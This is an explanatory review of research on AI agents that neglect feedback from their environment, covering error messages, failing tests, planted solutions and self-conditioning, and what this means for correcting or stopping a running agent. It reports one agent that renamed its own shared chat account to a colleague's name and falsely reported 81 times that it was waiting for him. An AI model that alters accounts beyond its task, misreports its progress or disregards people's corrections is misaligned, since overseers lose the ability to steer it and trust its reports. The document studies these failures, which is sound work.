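# How AI agents neglect feedback from their environment, and whether it makes them harder to correct or stop

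## The agent loop and what counts as neglected feedback

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions, such as editing code, filling in web forms or sending messages, and reading their results. Feedback is anything that comes back during a run and bears on whether the agent's plan is working, such as a command's output, a changed page, an error or a correction from a person. Agents sometimes carry on as if they had never received it. This mostly wastes time when the feedback is about a missing file, but it matters more when a person is trying to correct the agent, because a correction typed in during a run is one more piece of text that the model may or may not act on. How far people can steer a running agent therefore depends partly on how often it disregards feedback and at what point the feedback gets lost.

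### How the loop works

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that builds the model's input, runs its tools and can end the run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool.

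The model's only contact with the machine it works on is the text that the harness sends. The context window limits how much the model can read and write in one call, and a run with hundreds of tool calls can exhaust it. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the long input with a shorter version, which may omit an error message from early in the run. The harness can also end the loop without the model's cooperation, unlike a stop order written to the model.

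The practice of interleaving written reasoning with actions goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). They gave Google's PaLM-540B a few examples in which a person had written down thoughts between actions, and the model did the same on new tasks. A thought adds text that later steps can use, but it doesn't change the environment or produce an observation.

A little notation helps. Following Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, let $g$ be the goal, $a_t$ the action at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation that comes back after it, and $r_t$ the reasoning that the model wrote down, if any. The record of the run up to step $t$ is

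$$\tau_{\le t} = (o_0, r_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, r_t, a_t, o_t)$$

and the agent picks its next action according to

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t}),$$

where $\pi$, the policy, assigns a probability to each possible action. The complete record of a run is its trajectory. The second formula makes $o_t$ available to the next choice, but it does not guarantee that $o_t$ makes any difference. If the probabilities come out much the same with $o_t$ as without it, the loop is running and the feedback is doing nothing.

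Agents have neglected feedback from the start. Yao and colleagues read 50 question-answering runs in which their agent answered incorrectly. They attributed 47% of these failures to faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions without breaking out of the loop, and another 23% to searches that returned empty or useless results and threw the agent off course.

### Kinds of feedback

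Feedback comes in several forms, some much easier to overlook than others:

- Explicit errors: Git answers `fatal: not a git repository` when the agent tries to stage its files.
- Failing tests: after an edit, the project's test suite reports that a function now returns the wrong value.
- Empty output: a search finds nothing, or a command prints nothing at all.
- Observations that contradict a belief: in a text game used by Yao and colleagues, an agent that wrote no thoughts kept acting as if a sink basin held a pepper shaker, though the game's description showed none there.
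- Permission denials: the system refuses to let the agent write to a protected folder.
- Messages from people: in the simulated software firm that Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built for *TheAgentCompany*, a colleague told the agent whom to introduce itself to next, and the agent treated the task as finished.

### What neglect is, and what it is not

Feedback neglect occurs when an agent does not change course even though the model's input contains feedback that contradicts the agent's belief or plan. This definition covers only behaviour, so it applies whether the model missed the feedback, misread it or gave it too little weight. Neglect in this sense is not necessarily a mistake, since a test can be broken and a web page can contain false or hostile text.

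Some failures look like neglect, but the feedback may never have reached the model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, deliberately created this fault in an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-14B, which carried out household tasks in a text simulation. At one point in a run, the harness showed the agent either the observation from two actions earlier or a notice that no observation was available. The simulated house itself was unaffected. An agent that goes wrong because it received an old observation has not neglected feedback. The notice is a less clear case, because a missing observation is itself a reason to look again. Compaction can have the same effect as a faulty harness, so Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat losing evidence and failing to use it as separate faults.

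Feedback can also come too late. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents built on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository did not take it there but printed nothing, just as it does when it works. The agent then wrote every page in the wrong directory. No error appeared until step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository. The annotators placed the run's lock-in, the step after which they saw no correct recovery, at step 6. One can fault the agent for not checking which directory it was in, but for most of the run it had no error message to ignore.

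The third possibility is that the model reads the feedback correctly but lacks the skill to use it. Zhao and colleagues looked for the error that, in hindsight, determined the failure of each failed run, and traced 32.8% of these errors to missing knowledge or to a sound plan that the agent could not carry out. Distinguishing this from neglect takes an experiment. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed the complete solution to a task in the agent's environment, and agents often did not use it. When the researchers put the solution in the user's prompt or the agent's first piece of reasoning, the agents solved the task substantially more often. So they could use the information, at least when it appeared where they normally get instructions.

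### The links that feedback must pass

Between the environment's answer and a well-ended run lies a series of links, and feedback can fail at any of them.

1. Delivered: the harness puts the feedback into the model's input.
2. Noticed: the model's reasoning or its next actions show some trace of it.
3. Understood: the model takes it to mean what it does mean.
4. Belief revised: the agent stops relying on the assumption that the feedback contradicts.
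5. Action changed: the next steps differ from what the old plan called for.
6. Damage repaired: the agent undoes what its mistaken steps did.
7. Outcome reported: the agent gives the user a true account of how the run ended.

"Noticed" and "belief" are shorthand here. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a belief state $b_t$, its picture of the surroundings, which it updates from its memory, its last action and the new observation. Most agents don't store $b_t$ separately, so researchers can't read it directly and infer it from what the model writes and does. That inference can miss things. In the traces that Duan and colleagues studied, agents repaired 725 errors by themselves, and 172 of these errors disappeared without any visible sign that the agent had recognised them.

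The links also come apart in practice. In another of the runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to create a shared folder with `sudo`, the command that grants administrator rights, and got the reply `sudo: not found`. The program was simply not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the folder in its own home directory, where the task did not want it. The feedback had arrived and had changed the agent's actions, but it had failed at the third link. (The final listing shows root, the administrator account, as the folder's owner, which suggests that the agent had full rights all along.)

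### An agent that waited for itself

In one run from TheAgentCompany, the agent fails at nearly every link. Xu and colleagues briefly report that it renamed another user. Wang and colleagues, who discuss the run in a study of 95 other failed runs, checked the released trajectory and found that the agent had renamed its own account.

The agent ran on Amazon's Nova Pro. Its task was to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". It then guessed one address for the repository and one for the company wiki and ran two web searches, but none of these worked. Next it opened a private chat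 with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and sent him a message that began "Hi Alex". For the remaining 81 turns, it replied to every prompt to continue by saying that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had not copied the repository.

The feedback reached the model, whose input included two observations that contradicted what it was doing: the user directory listed two people called Alex Turner, and the header of the chat window showed Mike Chen's name. An outside observer cannot tell whether the model noticed them, but no later step used either. The agent kept acting on the belief that Alex had received the question. The lack of a reply was also feedback. One turn without a reply means little, but forty are fair evidence that something has gone wrong with the message. The agent never restored the renamed account, and rolling back the agent's own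 memory would not have restored it either, because the change was in a shared system. The agent also gave the same report of its actions 81 times, and the report was false because Alex had never received the question.

The agent did respond to some feedback. When the guessed addresses and the searches failed, it dropped them and tried something else. It reacted when its latest action plainly failed, but not to evidence against an assumption it had made many steps earlier. This is a single run by a model from 2024, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

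### Why the rates do not compare

Studies that do count report figures from 4% to 92%, and much of the spread comes from what each figure is a share of.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engländer and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | runs in which the agent used the planted solution | all runs | 37% |
| The same | the same | runs in which the agent had seen the solution | 46% |
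| Zhao and colleagues, seven models | runs whose decisive error came from ignoring a signal | failed runs | 4.1% |
| The same | runs in which the agent responded to at least one error signal before lock-in | failed runs with such a signal | 37% |
| Wang and colleagues, several multi-agent systems | runs in which no agent acted on contrary evidence | failed runs that contained such evidence | 88% |
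| Duan and colleagues, four models | errors that the agent repaired by itself | single errors | 52% |

The two figures from Zhao and colleagues describe the same failed runs. Ignoring a signal seldom starts the trouble (4.1%), but once it has started, most failing agents do not respond to the signals that follow. A reader who saw only one figure would think neglect was either rare or normal.

Failed runs are also a skewed sample, because runs in which the agent notices an error and fixes it tend to succeed and so aren't counted. In the same data, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. The table also gives a 92% response rate to error signals for successful runs. Only 74% of successful runs showed such a signal, so the 92% must be a share of those, and the 37% response rate for failed runs is likewise a share of the failed runs with a signal. On that reading, agents did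 not respond in roughly 44% of all runs with a signal, compared with 63% of the failed ones. The 63% may include runs whose first signal came only after lock-in, which would make them cases of late feedback.

Some failures are not caused by an agent. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 failed runs in one public collection had hit a crash caused by the model provider's content filter. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

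An error count depends on how researchers group repeated failures. Duan and colleagues treat repeated failed attempts at one problem as a single error, but count a new one if the problem returns after a repair. An agent that tries the same broken fix ten times adds one unrepaired error to their total, whereas a tally of ignored messages might add ten. Counting by run can classify a run as responsive even if the agent heeded one signal and ignored nine others.

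The models also differ, and none of the four studies in the table tested the leading systems of late 2026. Duan and colleagues used traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, and gpt-oss-120b is an open model from 2025. Comparisons within one study are therefore the most reliable, since the tasks and counting method stay fixed and only the model, the harness or the kind of feedback changes.

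## Why observations the agent did not expect go unused

A command usually returns more than the agent was looking for. An agent that lists a folder to find one script also sees the names of the other files, and one of those may matter more than the script. Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions in such places, then counted how often agents saw them and how often they acted on them. They also varied the model, the tools and the instructions while keeping the tasks the same, which gives some idea of why agents ignore what they have read.

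### Planted solutions

The experiment used three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench contains 80 command-line tasks, and in SWE-Bench Verified, agents repair real bugs in Python projects. In both, the researchers put a script named `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the agent uses simulated apps to do everyday chores, such as managing email or messaging friends. There, the researchers added a command to the `cli --help` menu, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

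An attempt counts as a discovery when some command brings the file name or menu entry into the agent's input. It counts as an interaction when the agent issues a command that refers to the solution, so opening the file is enough. Both rates come from the same formula. Suppose an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task, and $m$ of them lack the event in question, whether discovery or interaction. The task's score for $k$ attempts is then

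$$1-\frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that the event occurs in none of $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$, so the score is the chance that it occurs in at least one of them. Averaging the scores over all tasks gives discovery@$k$ or interaction@$k$.

If an agent attempts a task ten times, sees the file in eight attempts and opens it in four, then for $k=1$ discovery is $1-2/10=0.8$ and interaction is $1-6/10=0.4$. For $k=3$, discovery is 1, because the agent missed the file in only two attempts, so any three attempts include at least one in which it saw the file. Interaction is $1-\binom{6}{3}/\binom{10}{3}=1-20/120\approx 0.83$. An agent that ignores the file in most attempts can therefore look responsive if it gets several tries. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b went from 37% at $k=1$ to 82.5% at $k=10$. The $k=1$ figure matters most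 because a user normally runs an agent once.

The main comparison covered gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 (an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu) and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further on terminal tasks. The last column shows how many tasks gpt-oss-120b solved on the first attempt, without and with the planted solution.

| Benchmark | discovery@1 | interaction@1 | Solved by gpt-oss-120b |
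|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% → 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% → 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% | 40.5% → 43.1% |

The models differ more than these ranges suggest. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b ignored the solution in 54% of the runs where it saw it. For GLM-4.7, the figure calculated from the published rates is about 37%, so the paper's general claim that agents ignore discovered solutions in most trials does not hold for GLM-4.7 on this benchmark.

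AppWorld's discovery rate is high because the instructions told the agent to run `cli --help` before anything else, which made the "solution" entry hard to miss. In one run, gpt-oss-120b copied all eleven menu entries into its reasoning, including "solution". But its task was to message some friends, so it was looking for a phone app, and it went on to look up phone contacts.

A planted solution doesn't contradict the agent's assumptions, and an agent that overlooks it may still do the task properly. GLM-4.7 solved 62–63% of the AppWorld tasks whether or not a solution was planted. So these rates measure whether an agent uses relevant information it did not request, which is broader than feedback neglect. An error message that blocks the current plan is presumably harder to overlook.

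### What raises and lowers use

More reasoning helps agents use unexpected observations, at least on some tasks. gpt-oss-120b has three settings for how much it reasons before acting. On Terminal-Bench, the share of runs in which it used a solution it had seen rose from 18% at low effort to 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, that share stayed between zero and 0.5% at every setting.

Instructions also help, but only partly. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 23% of all Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore its surroundings first raised this to 29%, and further advice to be curious or to reflect after each step added only about one percentage point. The most effective prompt, which produced the 37% in the table, told it to investigate every file it discovered before starting the task. Even with this prompt, it didn't open the solution file in more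 than half of the runs in which it saw the file.

Engländer and colleagues also tested a user message, sent when the file first appeared, that asked the agent to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Interaction rose from 37% to 53%. The message didn't point to the file, but timing it required an observer who already knew that something important had turned up. An instruction to find and execute `solution.sh` brought interaction to 95% and task success to 82%. With no file in the environment, gpt-oss-120b solved 62% of the tasks when the solution was in its first piece of reasoning and 76% when it was in the user's prompt.

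Extra tools had the opposite effect, making agents less likely to use the solutions they discovered. On SWE-Bench, the researchers compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file editor, using two models in two harnesses. Use of discovered solutions was lower with the editor in all four comparisons. For gpt-oss-120b, it fell from about 18% to 11% in one harness and from 18% to 9% in the other. Agents that opened the solution did so at about the same point with the editor as without it (a median of step 18 versus step 15), so the editor seems to reduce exploration rather than delay it. The researchers conjecture that a model with a familiar editing tool goes straight to editing.

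The editor also made agents better at the tasks. This partly conflicts with the paper's claim that the settings that maximise curiosity also give the best performance. The claim holds for the prompts tested, but a developer who chooses tools by benchmark score would pick the editor and get an agent that overlooks more unexpected observations.

Training also affects how often agents use unexpected observations. The researchers trained copies of Command A Reasoning on successful runs from different kinds of tasks. A copy trained on AppWorld solved 44% of AppWorld tasks at the first attempt, against 35% for a copy trained on a broad range of terminal tasks. But it used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%) and solved slightly fewer tasks over ten attempts. Training on the same kind of task is not always harmful. On SWE-Bench, a copy trained on software repairs used the solution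 more often than the terminal-trained copy did (21% against 15%). The harm seems to come from narrow training data.

They attribute this to training on successful demonstrations, in which the tool output nearly always fits the plan. A model trained on these runs learns to fetch what it needs but gets no practice with observations that should change its plan. This explanation is plausible but untested, and their attempts to train models to use unexpected observations failed. In one attempt, they removed files during a run and restored them later to get the model used to a changing environment, but interaction rates did not improve.

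Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, attribute the problem to how language models work. A model's weights stay fixed during a run and only its input changes, so they argue that the agent gathers observations without improving any model of its environment. But fixed weights can't fully explain the problem, because gpt-oss-120b, with the same weights, opened the solution in 95% of runs when told to. The paper's proposed tests may be more useful than this explanation. Before each action, the agent would predict what the environment will return, and the experimenter would score the prediction against the actual result. If the agent learns from what it sees, its predictions should improve more than those of a control agent that never received the observations. Unlike counting opened files, this would show whether an observation surprised the agent.

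### Whether agents avoid the solution on purpose

Engländer and colleagues have three kinds of evidence against the explanation that agents avoid a file marked as the solution because it looks like a trap or like cheating. If that explanation were right, the low rates would show caution instead of inattention.

Renaming the file made little difference. On Terminal-Bench, agents interacted with a file named `README.md` in 37.5% of runs, almost the same rate as for `solution.sh`. If the word "solution" had put the agent off, the neutral name should have done better. On SWE-Bench, a name that included an instruction to read the file first did slightly worse than plain `SOLUTION.sh` (7.0% against 8.4%).

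In runs where the agent never interacted with the solution, GLM-4.7 also classified what the agent wrote in the three turns after each time it saw the solution. It found no case in which an agent suspected that the solution was a trap. Agents explicitly preferred to solve the task independently in at most 4.9% of these runs. Most often, the agent did not mention the solution in its reasoning, as in half of gpt-oss-120b's runs on Terminal-Bench and 97% of its runs on SWE-Bench. In most of the remaining Terminal-Bench runs, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution but continued without pursuing it.

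Finally, more reasoning led the model to use the file more often. If it had been avoiding the file deliberately, more room to think about whether the file was legitimate should, if anything, have made it avoid the file more often.

There is good evidence that suspicion of a trap does not explain why agents left the file unused, and slightly weaker evidence that worry about cheating doesn't either. The classifier had no category for an agent that thinks using the file would break the rules. Such cases would probably have been classified as preference for the agent's own approach, which would cap them at 4.9%, but only if the agent wrote its reason down. The 95% rate of use under direct instructions is also inconclusive, because an instruction both points to the file and gives permission to use it. The message asking the agent to reflect is stronger evidence, because it gave no permission and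 still raised use by 16 percentage points.

The result may not apply to models trained not to use leaked answers. Such a model could use the answers just as rarely because of that training, rather than because it neglects unexpected observations. Only reading its reasoning, or repeating the test with information it can use without cheating, would show which explanation is right.

### Acting before the environment has answered

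Agents also miss observations because they do not wait for them. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied about 4,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified by 19 models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They use "overthinking" for an agent's tendency to rely on its own reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment, and they describe three patterns:

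- Analysis paralysis: the agent keeps elaborating plans for later steps and makes little progress on the error in front of it.
- Rogue actions: after a setback, the agent issues several dependent actions in one turn, as if each had already succeeded.
- Premature disengagement: the agent ends the task because it has reasoned that its fix works, or that the problem is unsolvable, and does not check.

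Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run from 0 to 10 without being told whether the agent had fixed the bug. A score of 0 to 3 meant that the agent always interacted with the environment, and 8 to 10 meant that it relied entirely on its own reasoning. Four experts also scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer tasks. In a straight-line fit, each extra point was associated with a drop of 7.9 percentage points in tasks solved for reasoning models and 15.9 for the others. But small models tend to score high and also tend to fail, so part of this slope probably reflects ability. A comparison within one model is more convincing. At low reasoning effort, o1 solved 21.0% of the tasks. Running it twice on each task and keeping the run with the lower overthinking score raised this to 27.3%. Keeping the lowest-scoring of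 three runs gave 30.3%, slightly better than a single run at high effort (29.1%) and somewhat cheaper. The judge read the whole run, though, so its scores may also reflect other signs of careless work.

The score measures whether an agent waits for a response from its environment, not whether it uses the response. An agent that ignores every error message can get a perfect score as long as it takes one action at a time. In one example from the scoring instructions, the model tries the same fix three times, despite getting the same error after each of the first two attempts. The prescribed score is 0, which is perfect, with the comment that being stuck in a loop is good.

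Giving one model more room to reason does not appear to cut it off from its environment. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 on the overthinking scale and other models 2.2, which seems to conflict with the findings of Engländer and colleagues. But o1 overthought slightly less at high effort than at low (2.4 against 2.8), which is consistent with the results from the planted solutions. The interface had a larger effect. When o1 requested tools through its built-in format for tool calls, its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains so large a gain, because it made a much smaller difference on a separate test of tool use.

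### Long inputs and accumulated failures

As a run goes on, each observation becomes a smaller part of the model's input. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that tool output took up the largest share of the input and kept growing in real user sessions with systems such as Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. If a stop order arrived inside tool output, the model would have to pick it out from all the other text.

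Models use long inputs unevenly. Earlier experiments reviewed in *CORVUS* (2026) found that models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt, and that a longer input can lower performance even when the model retrieves the relevant passage perfectly. Another review, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), cites a drop in web agents' success rate from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history, even though the relevant information was still in the context window.

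Longer runs also involve more steps, and each step is a chance to go wrong. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of more steps from that of longer input. Nine mostly small or older models, among them GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, did exercises such as tracking account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 when the models had the full history. With a shortened history the factor was about 0.50, so cutting the context made the decline steeper. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps drives the decline, not input length. That may be right for these exercises, where much of the history is needed, but the result is weak evidence about a coding agent with thousands of lines of irrelevant output in its input.

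Much of a search agent's history consists of failed searches, and agents sometimes seem to conclude too much from these failures instead of ignoring them. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 on questions that can take dozens of searches. The agents often gave up, or gave a wrong answer that they described as uncertain, long before their context window was full. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, this generally happened more often in those with a larger share of fruitless steps. The agents did this even on questions that the same model usually answered correctly in other attempts.

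Asking the agent up to two times to continue searching barely changed the share of GLM-4.7 runs on the BrowseComp benchmark that ended this way, which went from 58.2% to 57.8%. When the harness instead had the model replace its accumulated history with a summary at intervals, the share dropped to 1.4%, the average number of tool calls rose from 28 to 63, and accuracy rose from 34% to 49%, although many of the other runs then hit a limit without giving an answer. Shortening the record of the model's failures therefore did much more to keep it searching than a person's request did. Together with Mittal's result, this suggests that the effect of shortening a history depends heavily on what the history contains.

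### The model's own earlier errors

An agent's input also contains everything that the agent itself has written, including its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked whether those mistakes cause further ones. They began with a simple baseline. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$, and this falls to a chosen success rate $s$ after

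$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. With $p=0.99$ and $s=0.5$, that is about 69 steps, and with $p=0.999$ about 693. The formula assumes that $p$ stays constant throughout, and in their experiments it did not.

In a deliberately dull task, the model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each word. Every turn, it got another word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation got longer. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, any loss of accuracy at turn 100 had to come from the conversation's length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers increased the share of wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

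Larger models stayed more accurate over many turns, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but still got worse as the rate of planted errors rose. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way that fits it best, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum fits.

Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each turn afresh without referring to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results. Dropping older turns from the input helped, but only the latest total matters in this task, so the models didn't need the turns that were dropped.

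It is less clear how far thinking protects other models. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into the chat history of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as if the model had given them, then asked the same question again. Accuracy fell by 37% on average in spatial reasoning and 36% in coding. All three models got worse at spatial reasoning, including Gemini, which had a thinking budget. Here the model had a wrong answer to copy, whereas each turn of the adding task required a new sum. In seven small open models, at least three quarters of the wrong choices after ten exposures repeated the planted answer, which the researchers had picked at random.

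*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also reports that both reasoning models and ordinary ones are less accurate later in a long answer if they made mistakes earlier in it. This is a correlation, and a hard problem would cause both early and late mistakes. For now, the evidence that thinking prevents self-conditioning comes from one family of models and one kind of task.

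These experiments show that an agent's own earlier text makes it more likely to continue in the same way, a tendency that an error message would have to overcome. They don't show an agent overriding such a message, because none of them told the model it was wrong. Models also seem to examine their own text less critically. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) presented nine models with an identical wrong claim under different labels. The models explicitly rejected the claim more often when the label attributed it to an outside source than when it appeared as their own earlier reasoning. Final answers did not become more accurate, because the models often worked out the right answer without commenting on the error.

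Self-conditioning could explain why the agent reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner, since each report became part of the input for the next. It is hard to say how common self-conditioning is in real agent runs. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, though they note that this judgment is subjective on such tasks.

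Past errors can also be useful if the history shows how the agent repaired them. In the runs that Duan and colleagues analysed, agents repaired 57% of the errors that followed an earlier repair. The rate was 76% when the earlier and later errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were of different types. This pattern is consistent with agents reusing fixes they have already found, although some types of error may simply be easier to repair, which would inflate the 76% figure.

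### Newer models

The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026, and the newest in the planted-solution test is GLM-4.7. In November 2026, Amayuelas and colleagues still cited that test as their evidence that current agents fail to act on what they find. Agents may have improved somewhat since the test. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, attributes the steady growth in that length mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

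The only comparison between successive versions of a model gave mixed results. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.5 used the planted solution in about 38% of the runs where it saw it, and GLM-4.7 did so in about 63%. On AppWorld, GLM-4.7 solved more tasks than GLM-4.5 (62% against 41%) but used the solution command in 0.3% of runs, down from 2.5%.

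## How coding agents respond to error messages and failing tests

An agent can do its job without opening a file that nobody mentioned, but it has less excuse for ignoring an error message, which shows that its last step failed. A failing test is similar evidence about the agent's code. Coding agents encounter both constantly. The most detailed evidence on how they respond comes from Zhao and colleagues, who recorded when and why each failed run went wrong and whether the agent reacted to the errors it met.

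### How they labelled the runs

The runs combine seven models with three harnesses on Terminal-Bench tasks. The models are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Devstral 2. Of the harnesses, MiniSWE is lightweight, OpenHands offers many tools, and Terminus2 types into a live terminal session. About 71% of the runs came from an earlier public release, and the researchers generated the rest.

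Running 240 tasks with 21 combinations each should have produced 5,040 runs, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished. The researchers then kept only the 89 tasks with a nearly complete set of runs, which left 610 successes and 1,184 failures. The missing runs matter a little because they include those that timed out, and an agent that repeats a failing command until time runs out is a good example of neglect.

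Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people then read the whole run and settled on the final labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.83 for the cause of the failure and at least 0.94 for its timing. Both people started from the same draft, which probably raised their agreement.

### Early errors and late signs

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run: the decisive error ($t_{\text{err}}$), the lock-in step after which the run did not recover ($t_{\text{lock}}$), and the first visible sign that something was wrong, such as an error message ($t_{\text{obs}}$). Some runs have no such sign.

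The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first visible sign of the error at about step 16. The typical error therefore occurred about a quarter of the way through the run and became visible only after the halfway point.

Although these medians are about five steps apart, agents had a median of only one step to correct a decisive error. The researchers call this interval, $t_{\text{lock}}-t_{\text{err}}$, the fix window. The two figures differ because the window varies so much between runs. In 39% of failed runs, the decisive error and lock-in fell on the same step, while 239 runs (20%) remained recoverable for more than ten steps. A sign can also appear before lock-in, while the agent still has time to use it.

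An agent might still be able to recover after the step that annotators mark as lock-in. If it could have fixed its mistake at step 30 but never did, the annotators could still place lock-in at step 12. Where they place it therefore depends partly on how the agent behaved, which makes lock-in awkward to use when explaining that behaviour.

### What caused the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues assigned each decisive error one of nine causes, which they sorted into three groups. In the largest group, which they call epistemic, the information needed to avoid the error was available, but the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it.

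| Group | Cause | What the agent did | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect | ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | misinterpreted output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Premature action | acted before doing basic checks | 3.7% |
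| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | chose a reasonable plan but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
| | Other | | 0.6% |

Agents misused available information in 57.9% of failures but ignored a signal in only 4.1%. Much of the difference arises because "available" information includes the task description and anything the agent could have obtained by running one command, as well as output it had already received. Only that output is feedback. For example, an agent that assumes it is in the right folder could have checked, but it has not ignored any feedback.

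Timing explains the rest, because the label describes what triggered the decisive error, and at step 7 the agent has usually seen no contrary evidence yet. An agent that makes a false assumption then and ignores ten later error messages can still be counted under "false premise". Misreading output is also neglect if the agent continues with a plan that the output contradicts. Including such cases raises the share from 4.1% to at most 8.5%, or about 100 of the 1,184 failures.

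The epistemic share ranged from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2. A high share can mean that a model has few gaps in its knowledge, so other causes account for most of its failures. Multiplying the share by the failure rate removes this distortion and gives the percentage of all runs that failed because of epistemic errors. For Claude Sonnet 4, this was about 48% in Terminus2 but 37% in OpenHands, so the harness seems to matter even when the model stays the same.

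### Two misleading replies

The run in which GPT-5 built a website in the wrong directory shows how an agent can create its own silence. At step 2 it looked for the hidden `.git` folder that marks a repository and tried to move to the folder containing it:

`REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"`

Git's later error implies that the search found nothing. In that case, `dirname` turns the empty result into `.`, the current folder, and `cd .` succeeds without changing folders, so the shell had no error to report. GPT-5 had written a command that prints nothing whether or not it finds the repository, and it treated the lack of output as success.

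At step 6, the agent ran `git branch --show-current` and `git checkout -b main`, and the published excerpt again shows no output. This is harder to explain, because outside a repository both commands normally stop with the same fatal error that appeared at step 23. Either the excerpt omits the message or the harness did not deliver it. If the agent received the message, it ignored feedback 17 steps before the annotators placed the first visible sign.

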